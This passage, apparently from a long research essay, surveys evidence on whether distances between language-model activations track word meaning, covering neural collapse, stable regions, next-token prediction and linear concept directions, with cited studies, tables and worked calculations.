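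Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, warns about this from experience, because a measure with the same fourth power had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of that work. The new version, a preprint by a single author, uses proportions instead, which don't depend on the length of the vectors. It covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao grouped activations at the next-to-last layer by the token that came next, averaged each group, and used k-means to sort the averages into ten categories. The total variation then divides exactly into three parts, as in these four models:

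| Model | Among contexts with the same next token | Among tokens in one category | Among categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

The first column has by far the largest values, whereas full collapse would make them zero. They lie between 79% and 91% in every model except GPT-2 XL, where the value is 69%, and show no consistent trend with model size. At this layer, language models are therefore far from collapse onto next tokens.

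The figures are also hard to reconcile with the view that distance reflects meaning at every scale. Only about 4% to 12% of the variation inside a category comes from differences between its tokens' averages. The rest comes from differences between contexts that lead to the same token. Some of those differences may well be meaningful, but they will obscure the differences between tokens in comparisons of single occurrences, which is a reason to average over many sentences first.

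Abrahao also proves, for a simple case, that this variation can't disappear. Suppose a category contains just two tokens, a and b, and let q be the probability that the model gives to a, assuming that one of the two comes next. The model computes q from the dot product of the activation with the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. If q varies from one context to another, the activation must vary too. Let D be the average squared distance of the category's activations from their mean. Then

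D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

where q̄ is the average of q and R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the output vectors. I is the information that the context gives about which of the two tokens comes next, measured with natural logarithms.

If R = 1 and q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, then I is 0.37 and D must be at least 1.47. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the minimum for D is only 0.08. Collapse is therefore impossible when the context largely determines which member of a category appears, but near-collapse is possible under the theorem when the context has little effect. Abrahao conjectures that the result extends to larger categories but does not prove it.

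In four models, the tokens of a category were further apart, on average, when the context gave more information about the choice among them. The rank correlations between distance and information ranged from 0.58 to 0.85 for divisions into more than ten categories, and from 0.64 to 0.83 when the categories came from 25 broad senses in WordNet. These correlations compare whole categories, so they do not show whether the closest members of a category are the most similar in meaning.

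### Long contexts and the end of training

A different argument for collapse starts from a weakness in the theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, in which two contexts end up close together because they share possible next tokens. A context of thousands of tokens almost never occurs twice, so it has only one next token in the training text and shares none with contexts followed by a different token. If all next tokens are equally common, the theory of neural collapse then predicts that contexts with different next tokens become equally far apart, however similar the contexts are.

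Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with small transformers and invented languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs consists of a unique number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape. For example, "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". Two colours and four shapes make eight labels. The loss doesn't treat "red circle" as more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

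After 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had closer activations than inputs that shared neither. In some models, the correlation between closeness and the number of shared attributes was close to 1. By 10,000 passes, much of this structure had faded, and distance depended mainly on whether two inputs had the same label. The largest models showed both the early structure and its later collapse most clearly.

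This is the best available demonstration that training can first create graded similarity and then remove it. It is doubtful that this applies to large language models, since they usually see most of their text only once. Zhao and colleagues leave that case open and point out that the first few tokens of a text do recur with different continuations. In their most complex language, models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the early structure, which is relevant because real models have far fewer dimensions than labels. The structure could also remain visible in earlier and intermediate layers even if the last layer collapsed.

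Results are more mixed for real models saved at different stages of training. In the Pythia models, Abrahao found that the share of variation among categories rose from about 3% to a peak of 15–21% within the first 512 training steps. It then fell to about 6%, but later grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. In OLMo-2-1B, it was 20% after about a billion tokens, 8% after 21 billion and 11% after 4 trillion. Coarse structure thus weakens after an early peak, as in the invented languages, but then partly recovers. Abrahao interprets the later stage as a shift of variation towards context, which is close to the opposite of collapse.

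### Recovering classes from a collapsed network

Even when a network does collapse, the little variation that remains can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 network using only these five merged labels until its activations had collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures.

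The researchers then reduced each cluster's activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together, and divided them into two groups with k-means. They used the resulting ten groups as labels to train a linear classifier on the full activations. On test images, the classifier identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten from the start.

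Since k-means doesn't name its groups, Yang and colleagues tried every way of matching groups to classes and reported the best score. Choosing the best match can't explain the result, because splitting each label at random would give an accuracy of only about 50%. In the original space, two images from the same original class were also still closer on average at the end of training than two images from the different classes merged under one label. The sub-clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

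Separating airplanes from dogs is an easy test, however, more like separating nouns from verbs than horses from donkeys. Yang and colleagues ran a harder test with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 official groups of five similar classes. After they trained a network on the 20 groups, its activations for bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, but apart from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together, but apart from the other invertebrates in their group. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the classes within a group separated much better.

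The CIFAR-100 result partly supports both views. The most similar classes were the closest, as they should be if distance reflects similarity, but the finest distinctions seem to have disappeared. The evidence is a set of t-SNE plots that the researchers judged by eye, and t-SNE can distort distances. The sub-clusters also appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and their strength varied with the learning rate and weight penalty.

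For language models, the experiment mainly shows that a lack of spread inside a cluster doesn't imply a lack of meaning. A network may keep differences in its input even when the labels don't require them. A language model also starts with different static embeddings for "horse" and "donkey", so some difference between them could survive in the same way. But even if a difference survives, distances inside the cluster don't necessarily follow similarity of meaning.

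### Stable regions

A difference between two activations can also persist but have little effect on the model's output. In a functional version of the second view, activations lie in regions, and an activation's exact position within its region hardly changes what the later layers compute.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such regions in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and three Qwen2 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They took two prompts and recorded the activations A and B at the last token of each, after the first layer. Then they ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with a point on the straight line from A to B. If F is the activation that comes out of the last layer, the change in output is

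d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where α goes from 0 at A to 1 at B. They calculated this at 50 values of α and divided each result by d(1), the change at the end of the line.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". As α increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B changed little at first, then abruptly, then little again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the two activations lie in different stable regions with a sharp boundary between them.

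They repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The steepest part of the curve was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. The steepening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so training produces the regions. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they do not explain the exception.

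When the two prompts were similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves were nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. But a straight line means the output changes steadily from A to B, which would be unexpected if position inside a region didn't matter.

Dividing by d(1) hides how much the output changed, because every curve then ends at 1. Suppose the total change is 2 for a similar pair and 100 for a dissimilar pair. A quarter of the way along, the similar pair's straight curve is at 0.25, which is a change of 0.5. If the dissimilar pair's curve is at 0.05 there, in its "flat" part, its output has changed by 5, ten times as much. A straight curve could therefore come from an output that barely moves, as the functional version requires, or from a substantial, graded response. The values of d(1) would distinguish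 these two cases.

Janiak and colleagues tested only three similar and three dissimilar pairs of prompts, and one of the dissimilar pairs ended in "call her" and "call him". These pronouns are close in meaning, but the model predicted "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". The regions may therefore follow likely next words more than meaning. However, "her" and "him" would probably fall in the same coarse cluster, so a boundary between them suggests that a single cluster can contain several regions. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

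The 1,000 pairs from books have a different problem. The model still had the first prompt as its context, so at α = 1 it combined the last token of one text with the beginning of another. *Activation plateaus*, a forum post from a 2025 research fellowship, describes a cleaner design in which the two texts are identical except for the last token.

### Why the output resists small changes

Before the work on OLMo and Qwen2, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found in *Interim research report* that small changes to real activations in GPT-2 affect the output less than expected. They proposed that the model is correcting errors. Many researchers think that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles. Each active feature would then produce a faint false signal along other directions, which the model would have to suppress.

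If this is right, a model should barely respond to small changes in most directions but respond more to changes along its feature directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tests this prediction and finds that the resistance to change does depend on direction. A stable region could then still contain fine differences in meaning, provided that they lie along feature directions. But overall distance would be a poor guide to those differences, because it gives equal weight to directions that barely affect the model.

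Later layers may also cancel small changes more generally. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major families of open models. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations lie in distinct basins and that the layers draw nearby points towards them. Artificial activations with similar statistics don't share this geometry, so the basins aren't simply a result of where activations tend to lie.

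The functional version depends on how large these regions or basins are compared with a coarse cluster, which is unknown. The later layers would tend to erase the difference between "horse" and "squid" if one basin held most of the animal nouns, but preserve it if each noun had its own. Janiak and colleagues didn't estimate the size or number of their regions. One could test this directly by moving activations between pairs of nouns in the same cluster, recording the undivided change in output, and comparing it with human ratings of how similar the nouns are. A cruder test would be to replace each activation with its cluster's centroid and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

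## The case that neighbours share likely next words, not meanings

A language model is trained only to predict the next token. According to the third of the four views, two activations are therefore close when the model predicts similar next tokens from both, so words with similar meanings are neighbours only to the extent that similar words follow them.

Words with similar meanings don't always have the same likely next words. The next word after "fond", "capable" or "afraid" is very often "of". "Keen" is closer in meaning to "fond" than "capable" is, but "on" or "to" usually follows it. If neighbours share likely next words rather than meanings, "fond" should be nearer to "capable" than to "keen".

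### Why the last layer encodes the next-token distribution

At the last layer, part of this view follows from how the model computes its output. Let h be the activation that the model multiplies by its output vectors, and let w_v be the output vector of token v. The log-probability that v comes next is

log p(v) = w_v · h − log Z(h)

where Z(h), the sum of exp(w_u · h) over every token u in the vocabulary, makes the probabilities add up to 1. This normalising term is the same for every token, so it disappears if one subtracts the average over the vocabulary from both sides:

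log p(v) − average log p = (w_v − w̄) · h

Here w̄ is the mean of the output vectors. The next-token distribution determines the left-hand side for every v, which gives one linear equation per token for the unknown entries of h. Let W be the centred output matrix, whose rows are w_v − w̄. If W has full column rank, meaning that no direction in activation space is at right angles to all its rows, only one h satisfies the equations. Two contexts with exactly the same next-token distribution must then have the same activation, as in the matrix account of next-token training.

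Suppose there are only three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The log of the ratio of the first probability to the third is the first entry of h, and the log of the ratio of the second to the third is the second entry, so the probabilities determine h completely. If the second output vector were (2, 0) instead, the second entry of h would never affect a score, so the activations (1, 0) and (1, 50) would give identical predictions.

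*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) analyses both situations in general. It subtracts the output vector of one fixed token instead of the mean used in the derivation above, but the rank is the same. When the output vectors don't span the whole space, only part of the activation contributes to the prediction. Full rank requires more tokens than dimensions, which language models usually have.

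The derivation allows last-layer activations to reflect meaning, since "horse" and "donkey" may well have similar continuations. But it implies that, under full rank, any difference in meaning between two of these activations also changes the next-token probabilities, if only slightly.

### Similar predictions from distant activations

The result applies to identical distributions, but nearly identical ones can come from activations that are far apart. With the first set of output vectors above, the activations (10, 0) and (10, −20) both give the first token a probability of over 99.99%, although they are 20 apart. The activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart, but the first token's probability rises from 33% to 58% between them. When a model is almost certain of the next token, large differences in the scores of the other tokens hardly change the probabilities.

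The output matrix may also respond much more to some directions than to others. If σ is the smallest singular value of W, then

‖W(h − h′)‖ ≥ σ‖h − h′‖

When σ is small, two activations can be far apart and still produce nearly the same log-probabilities. But very close neighbours must share likely next words, because their scores for token v can differ by at most ‖w_v‖ times the distance between them.

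Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove a related result about pairs of models. They construct two models that favour the same label for every input, but no linear map can match their activations. As the output vectors grow longer, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions falls towards zero, but the activations don't change. Two contexts in one model differ from this case because they share an output matrix, but in both cases the divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens. If two models are close on a stricter measure, which Nielsen and colleagues define from log-probabilities, their activations must be similar up to a linear map.

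Transformers complicate this further by normalising the last activation before multiplying it by the output matrix, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying the original vector by a positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, doesn't change the result. The main alternative, root-mean-square normalisation, keeps a vector's direction and discards its length, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025).

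The h in the derivation is therefore the activation after normalisation. Before normalisation, a vector and three times that vector can be far apart but lead to the same prediction. Euclidean distance between raw last-layer activations thus includes differences in length that don't affect the output. Cosine similarity avoids this for root-mean-square normalisation. For layer normalisation, one also has to subtract the mean of each vector's entries first.

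### Why earlier layers can keep more

No such argument applies to earlier layers, because the layers after them can erase differences between activations. Later layers also add information from other tokens, so two contexts could have the same activation at one layer but different final predictions.

For example, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial sequences, using a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but it helps to determine the third, so an ideal predictor must store the first bit before it affects any prediction. More generally, the predictor must keep track of its belief state, a set of probabilities for where the process is in its three-bit cycle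 and what it has stored. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities as others.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations, joined across all layers, to the ideal belief states, then compared distances between pairs of states. Distances in the mapped activations closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The last layer alone did not represent the belief states, which can happen because the output no longer needs those distinctions. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves more generally that the input to a next-token predictor's output step need not contain the full belief state.

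Shai and colleagues fitted the map to recover belief states, so their result applies to distance within a selected part of the activation and doesn't show that distance across the whole activation follows the same pattern. For ordinary text, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Future Lens* that a single activation at some layers of the model GPT-J-6B was enough to predict the model's subsequent tokens with over 48% accuracy. Middle layers therefore contain information about later words as well as the next one.

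### The current word and the next word

An activation also contains information about the word the model has just read. In *Putting words in context*, Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019) separated this from information about the next word. They used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before transformers, with three hidden layers that processed text in both directions. For each word, they collected "current" states, which the network computes after reading the word, and "predictive" states from the neighbouring positions, which it uses to predict the word without reading it.

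They then trained small networks to recover two things from each kind of state. One was the word's static embedding. The other was the average embedding of substitutes that people had suggested for the word in its sentence, such as "program" and "series" for "show" in a passage about television. The table gives the average cosine between the recovered vector and the true one:

| States | Layer | Static embedding of the word | Average of its substitutes |
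|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Current | 2 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Current | 3 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Predictive | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Predictive | 2 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Predictive | 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

In layers closer to the output, the current states become less informative about the word itself, and the predictive states become more informative about the word to come. Aina and colleagues attribute this to the network having to process one word while predicting another. But the current states lose very little information about the substitutes, so they mainly lose the word's identity rather than its meaning in context. Some of the loss may also reflect how hard it is to reverse three layers of processing.

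A left-to-right transformer must do both tasks with the same activation. In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) studied where meaning is clearest in Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that contain the same word. They classified the word as having the same meaning in both sentences if the cosine between its two activations exceeded a threshold. They gave the model each sentence twice and used the word's activation from the second copy, so that the model had seen the whole sentence before reaching the word.

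In Llama 2, accuracy peaked at 68.1% at layer 8 of 32, against 50% for chance, and declined in higher layers. With the activation of the preceding token, from which the model predicts the target word, accuracy kept rising with depth. BERT-large is trained to restore hidden words, so the word it represents at a position is also the word it predicts there, and its accuracy peaked at 71.0% at layer 22 of 24. Since the test uses cosine directly, these results are good evidence that distance in Llama 2 shifts from the current word's meaning towards prediction. However, the test compares uses of one word, not different words in the same cluster.

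Newer work doesn't support a smooth shift from representing meaning in early layers to predicting the next word in late ones. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify the input token from its activation in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. The classifiers did well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the output. Scores on several tests of sentence meaning also dipped in the middle layers and recovered later, usually peaking in the last few layers, though not always the final one. These tests used vectors for whole sentences, so the pattern for single words may differ.

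Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, directly compared the distance between activations with the difference between predictions. They gave GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B pairs of sentences that used a word such as "mouse" in two different senses. In Qwen, the median cosine distance between the two uses was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late layers, with a rise at the very end. Distance also peaked in the middle layers of the other two models. The researchers estimated each layer's predictions by applying the output matrix to its activations. The divergence between the two predictions kept growing through the layers and was largest in the late ones, where the activations had moved closer together again.

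Distance and difference in prediction don't rise and fall together in these figures, but that doesn't refute the third view, because the figures are averages for whole groups of layers and the same cosine can have different effects at different depths. A better test would check whether, within a single layer, the pairs with more different predictions are also further apart. Some of the measured distance must also come from different preceding words rather than a difference in sense. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with a sentence about depositing money, but a left-to-right model has read only "The bank" when it computes the activation for "bank" in the first sentence.

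### Opposites, associates and divided words

Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are a natural test because they fit many of the same contexts. Either can complete "the water was too…", and either can come before a noun such as "water" or "weather". The next-word view and the distributional hypothesis are therefore both reasons to expect their activations to be close.

How similar people judge opposites to be depends on which other pairs they see. Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, cite a finding by Douglas Medin and colleagues that people judge "black" and "white" to be maximally dissimilar on their own, but more similar when "black" and "red" appear alongside. If "hot" and "cold" are close in a model, that is evidence against the claim that distance follows ratings of isolated pairs, but it doesn't show whether the cause is shared next words or shared use more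 generally.

Conversely, "cup" and "coffee" often occur together, but "of" tends to follow "cup", while "coffee" may come before "shop" or end a sentence. On the next-word view, the two words should therefore be some distance apart at the last layer. A model should also separate uses of the same word when they have different likely continuations, as can happen with the preposition "in". Those uses may or may not differ in sense.

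Chronis and Erk call words similar if they can fill the same slot, such as "rug" and "carpet", and related if they tend to occur together, such as "car" and "gasoline". They examined which layers of BERT match judgments of similarity and which match judgments of relatedness. For each word, they took up to 100 sentences from the British National Corpus and used k-means to divide the word's activations into groups of similar uses. They then compared two words by the highest cosine between any centroid of one and any centroid of the other. This lets "bishop" match "rabbi" through its religious uses and "rook" through its uses in chess.

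With layers numbered from 0 to 11, the rank correlation with SimLex-999 similarity ratings peaked at 0.608 at layer 8. For a set of verb similarity ratings, it peaked at 0.531 at layer 7. All four sets of relatedness ratings peaked at layer 11, where the correlation for a set of 3,000 pairs was 0.793. Similarity and relatedness don't separate perfectly by layer, since the correlation for one similarity set was almost the same at layer 11 (0.825) as at layer 9 (0.826).

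BERT's training casts doubt on the idea that its last layer reflects relatedness because it is closest to prediction. BERT is mainly trained to restore a hidden word from the text on both sides, so words that fit the same slot should produce similar activations near the output. That would favour similarity over relatedness. BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence follows another, and Chronis and Erk point out that its final layers are the most specific to that task. This might explain the emphasis on shared topics, but it is weak evidence about models that only predict the next token. The correlations also cover word pairs from many broad classes, so they don't show what distance reflects inside one cluster.

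### If meaning is use

A defender of the distributional hypothesis can reply that the next-word view draws a false contrast between likely next words and meanings. If meaning consists in use, an activation that reflects how people continue a text reflects meaning, and has nothing further to capture. On this account, the next-word view is wrong only because it covers too little of use. Harris defined a word's distribution by all its environments, and the next word is only one element of them.

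After "the soup was hot" and "the soup was cold", the next token could well be a comma in both cases. A few words later, however, one text might continue with "let it cool" and the other with "put it back on the stove". A model's activations at "hot" and "cold" need not differ if they represent only the next token, but they should if they represent the whole continuation.

Recent work suggests that large models do keep information of this kind. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that a linear map can recover belief states from the activations of large language models, and that the models' outputs reflect this information only imperfectly. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) defines a "next-token-invisible" component of a belief state, which matters only for later tokens, and cites a finding that language models maintain such components. As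 with Shai and colleagues' results, information that a linear map can recover may have little influence on overall distance.

One could test these views by taking many pairs of words from a single coarse cluster and recording the distance between their activations at a middle layer, the difference between their next-token distributions, and a human rating of how similar their meanings are. One would then compare pairs whose next-token distributions differ by the same amount. If the pairs with more similar meanings are still closer, likely next words can't fully explain distance at that layer. If the ratings make no difference, that would be good evidence that neighbours share likely next words rather than meanings. The difference between distributions should be measured with log-probabilities as well as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the divergence could miss differences among unlikely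 tokens.

One could then also control for the similarity of longer continuations, such as the next 50 tokens. If the ratings predicted distance before this step but not after, the distributionalist's account would fit best, since shared use would explain everything that the next word alone did not. If the ratings still predicted distance, the activations would reflect something about meaning that neither measure of use captured.

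## The case that finer meaning lies in directions, not overall distance

According to the fourth view, a language model does represent fine distinctions in meaning, but each distinction occupies only a few directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. Euclidean distance adds up the differences along every direction, including those unrelated to meaning, so the relevant differences can have little effect on the total.

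### How distance can hide a difference

Suppose two nouns in the same coarse cluster differ by 1 along a direction that separates animals from other things. They also differ by 0.1 along each of 2,500 other directions, which reflect context, such as the topic of the text. The contextual differences add up to √(2,500 × 0.1²) = 5, so the nouns are √(1² + 5²), or about 5.10, apart. If both were animals, they would be 5 apart. The difference along the animal direction is ten times as large as any other, but it increases the distance by only 2%.

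A slight change in context can outweigh the difference between an animal and a non-animal. If the contextual difference is 4.8 between "horse" and "table" and 5.2 between "horse" and "donkey", the total distances are 4.90 and 5.20, so "horse" is nearer to "table" than to "donkey". Someone who looked only at the animal direction would still classify all three words correctly.

The more the contextual difference varies from pair to pair, the less reliably distance reflects difference in kind. If the contextual difference were exactly 5 for every pair, nouns of different kinds would always be slightly further apart than nouns of the same kind, and distance would rank the pairs perfectly. Now suppose that half of the pairs differ in kind, and that the squared contextual difference averages 25 with a standard deviation of 2, regardless of kind. The correlation between squared distance and difference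 in kind is then 0.5/√(0.25 + 4), or about 0.24.

Averaging over sentences helps if the contextual differences are random. Schiekiera and colleagues used 50 sentences for each noun. With that many independent occurrences, the average squared contextual difference would fall from 25 to 0.5, leaving nouns of different kinds about 1.22 apart and nouns of the same kind about 0.71 apart. But averaging doesn't remove stable differences that have little to do with meaning, such as spelling, or the influence of a few outlier dimensions with very large values.

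### Categories as vectors

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what such directions should look like for nested categories, such as birds within animals. Their theory covers only last-layer activations and the output vectors used to score tokens. They first "whiten" the output vectors by subtracting the mean and rescaling so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They then transform the activations to match, which keeps the model's predictions the same.

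A category, in this theory, is a set of tokens. The vector for "animal", ℓ_animal, has to make animal words more likely when one adds it to an activation, without changing the odds between one animal and another. If g(y) is the whitened output vector of token y, adding ℓ_animal changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

ℓ_animal · (g(dog) − g(cat))

This must be zero, so every animal word must have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. With a suitable origin, every non-animal word has a dot product of zero with ℓ_animal. Park and colleagues then choose the length of ℓ_animal so that its dot product with any animal word equals its own squared length.

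Since all birds are animals, the bird vector should have the same component along ℓ_animal as any animal word. The step from "animal" to "bird" therefore has no component in that direction:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

In two dimensions, for instance, "animal" could be (2, 0), "bird" (2, 1) and "mammal" (2, −1). The step from "animal" to "bird" is then (0, 1), which is at right angles to the "animal" vector. If the two weren't at right angles, making a text more about animals would also make it more, or less, about birds in particular. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a polytope, a solid with one corner for each alternative.

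When steps in this geometry are at right angles, their squared lengths add up, so each level of the hierarchy contributes to the distance between two words. Distance could therefore still reflect finer similarity of meaning. The fourth view depends on the further assumption that the vectors contain a great deal unrelated to these categories.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the model Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words, looking for a direction along which those words have nearly equal values, far from the values for the rest of the vocabulary. Then they projected the other 30% onto that vector, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most noun categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and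 random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members were also close to 0.

They also calculated the effect of adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to an activation. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between individual mammals and reptiles did shift. These effects depend only on the output vectors, so they are the same in every context and don't show whether the model's earlier layers use such directions. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers as an open question.

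### Geometry that nonsense categories share

The right angles are weaker evidence than the held-out words, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. In n dimensions, the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on categories that shouldn't have this geometry. They tried emotions and found that words for joy were roughly at right angles to the sadness direction, although one might expect opposites to have negative values on it. Nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, looked just as orthogonal as the animal categories and also formed polytopes. The animal categories even formed polytopes when the team replaced the model's output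 vectors with random ones.

Whitening contributes to this by pushing the vocabulary vectors towards right angles with one another. Golechha and colleagues give the example of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, where whitening can make their vectors all exactly orthogonal. If a, b and c are called "bleggs" and a alone is called a "lant", Park and colleagues' scaling gives a blegg vector of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and a lant vector of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step between them is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the blegg vector is zero, as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its tokens can't all be orthogonal, but most pairs can come close.

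Park and colleagues had included controls for this. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to category moved far from zero. This control is weak because subtracting an unrelated vector of equal length from any vector gives a difference whose cosine with the unrelated vector is about −0.71. In a better control, they fitted each category's vector to a separate random 70% of its words. The cosines stayed close to zero for the real output vectors but fell to about −0.2 for shuffled ones. The vectors for "bird" and "animal" then come from partly different words, so the right angle appears only if the animal direction also fits birds that weren't used to find it. This control is therefore another version of the held-out test, which the criticism doesn't undermine.

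Even where the hierarchy is real, it may not require a special mechanism. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives a similar geometry from the fact that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other more often. Nava and Wyart prove that when this holds, the main components of word vectors separate broad branches first and narrower ones later, much as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's account. In a small tree of organisms, one component divides plants from animals, and the next two divide birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. They think these word statistics explain the roughly right angles in real models.

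Their figures also show how weakly distance can reflect a hierarchy. For the organisms, they fit the similarity of two words with the curve 1.967e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between the words in the tree. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, and "bird" and "flower" are four. If the dot products of the word vectors follow this curve exactly, the distances between the vectors are 1.90 and 1.98. The order is correct, but "bird" is only 4% further from "flower" than from "fish", so a little unrelated variation could reverse it.

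### What labels can find

A general objection to this kind of evidence is that a researcher with labels can find a direction for almost any distinction. Suppose someone labels 50 nouns 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and each noun's activation has 2,048 numbers. Finding a direction that reproduces the labels means solving 50 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns. A solution exists whenever the activations are linearly independent, and 50 vectors in that many dimensions almost always are. Finding a direction that separates 50 nouns into animals and other things is therefore no evidence that the model represents animals.

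The usual reply is to test the direction on held-out words and repeat the procedure with control labels. A direction fitted to labels assigned by coin toss would classify only about half of new nouns correctly, and Park and colleagues' shuffled vectors failed in a similar way. However, Park and colleagues had added plurals and capitalised forms to their word lists. Splitting such lists by word form can put "dog" in the fitting set and "Dogs" in the test set, and their vectors may be close whether or not the model groups animals together. Shuffling also destroys this closeness, so the control can't rule it out as the reason for a good test result.

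In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used a stricter split that held out whole branches of a hierarchy. For places, they fitted their method to Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on Asia and Africa. They also studied intermediate layers and names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters across five domains, keeping only the facts that each model could already reproduce.

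Their method fits a linear map that approximates how a model gets from an item to its parent category, for example from "Osaka" to "Japan" after the words "Osaka is part of". Applying the map in reverse to the activations for "Japan" gives a direction that things in Japan should share. The researchers then assigned each item to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation. As a baseline, they used the average activation of each parent's members in place of this direction. The accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B were:

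| Domain | Average of members | Direction from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 41% | 68% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% |
| People | 47% | 89% |
| Organisations | 35% | 93% |
| Organisms | 44% | 72% |

A category's centroid is the average of its members, so the activations contain information about categories that a comparison with centroids misses. This supports the fourth view only indirectly, because the centroid with the largest dot product isn't always the nearest one.

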